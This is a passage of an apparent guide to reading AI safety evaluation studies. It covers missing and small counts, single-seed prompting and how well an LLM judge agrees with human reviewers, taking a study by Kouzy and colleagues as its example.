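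4. **Look for zeros, small counts and missing cases.** A rate of 0% needs its number of cases, and a large relative change needs its number of events. Kouzy and colleagues planned 1,680 conversations and left out 408 because a response failed or broke off. The model with the highest unsafe rate, a version of DeepSeek R1 at 36.8%, kept only 38 of its 120.
5. **Ask about seeds and the judge.** Kouzy and colleagues submitted each prompt once, so they can't tell how often a response would change on a second try. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, gave the same overall classification as the human reviewers in 72.7% of 88 pilot conversations. A reader would want to know whether it made the same mistakes on both kinds of question.
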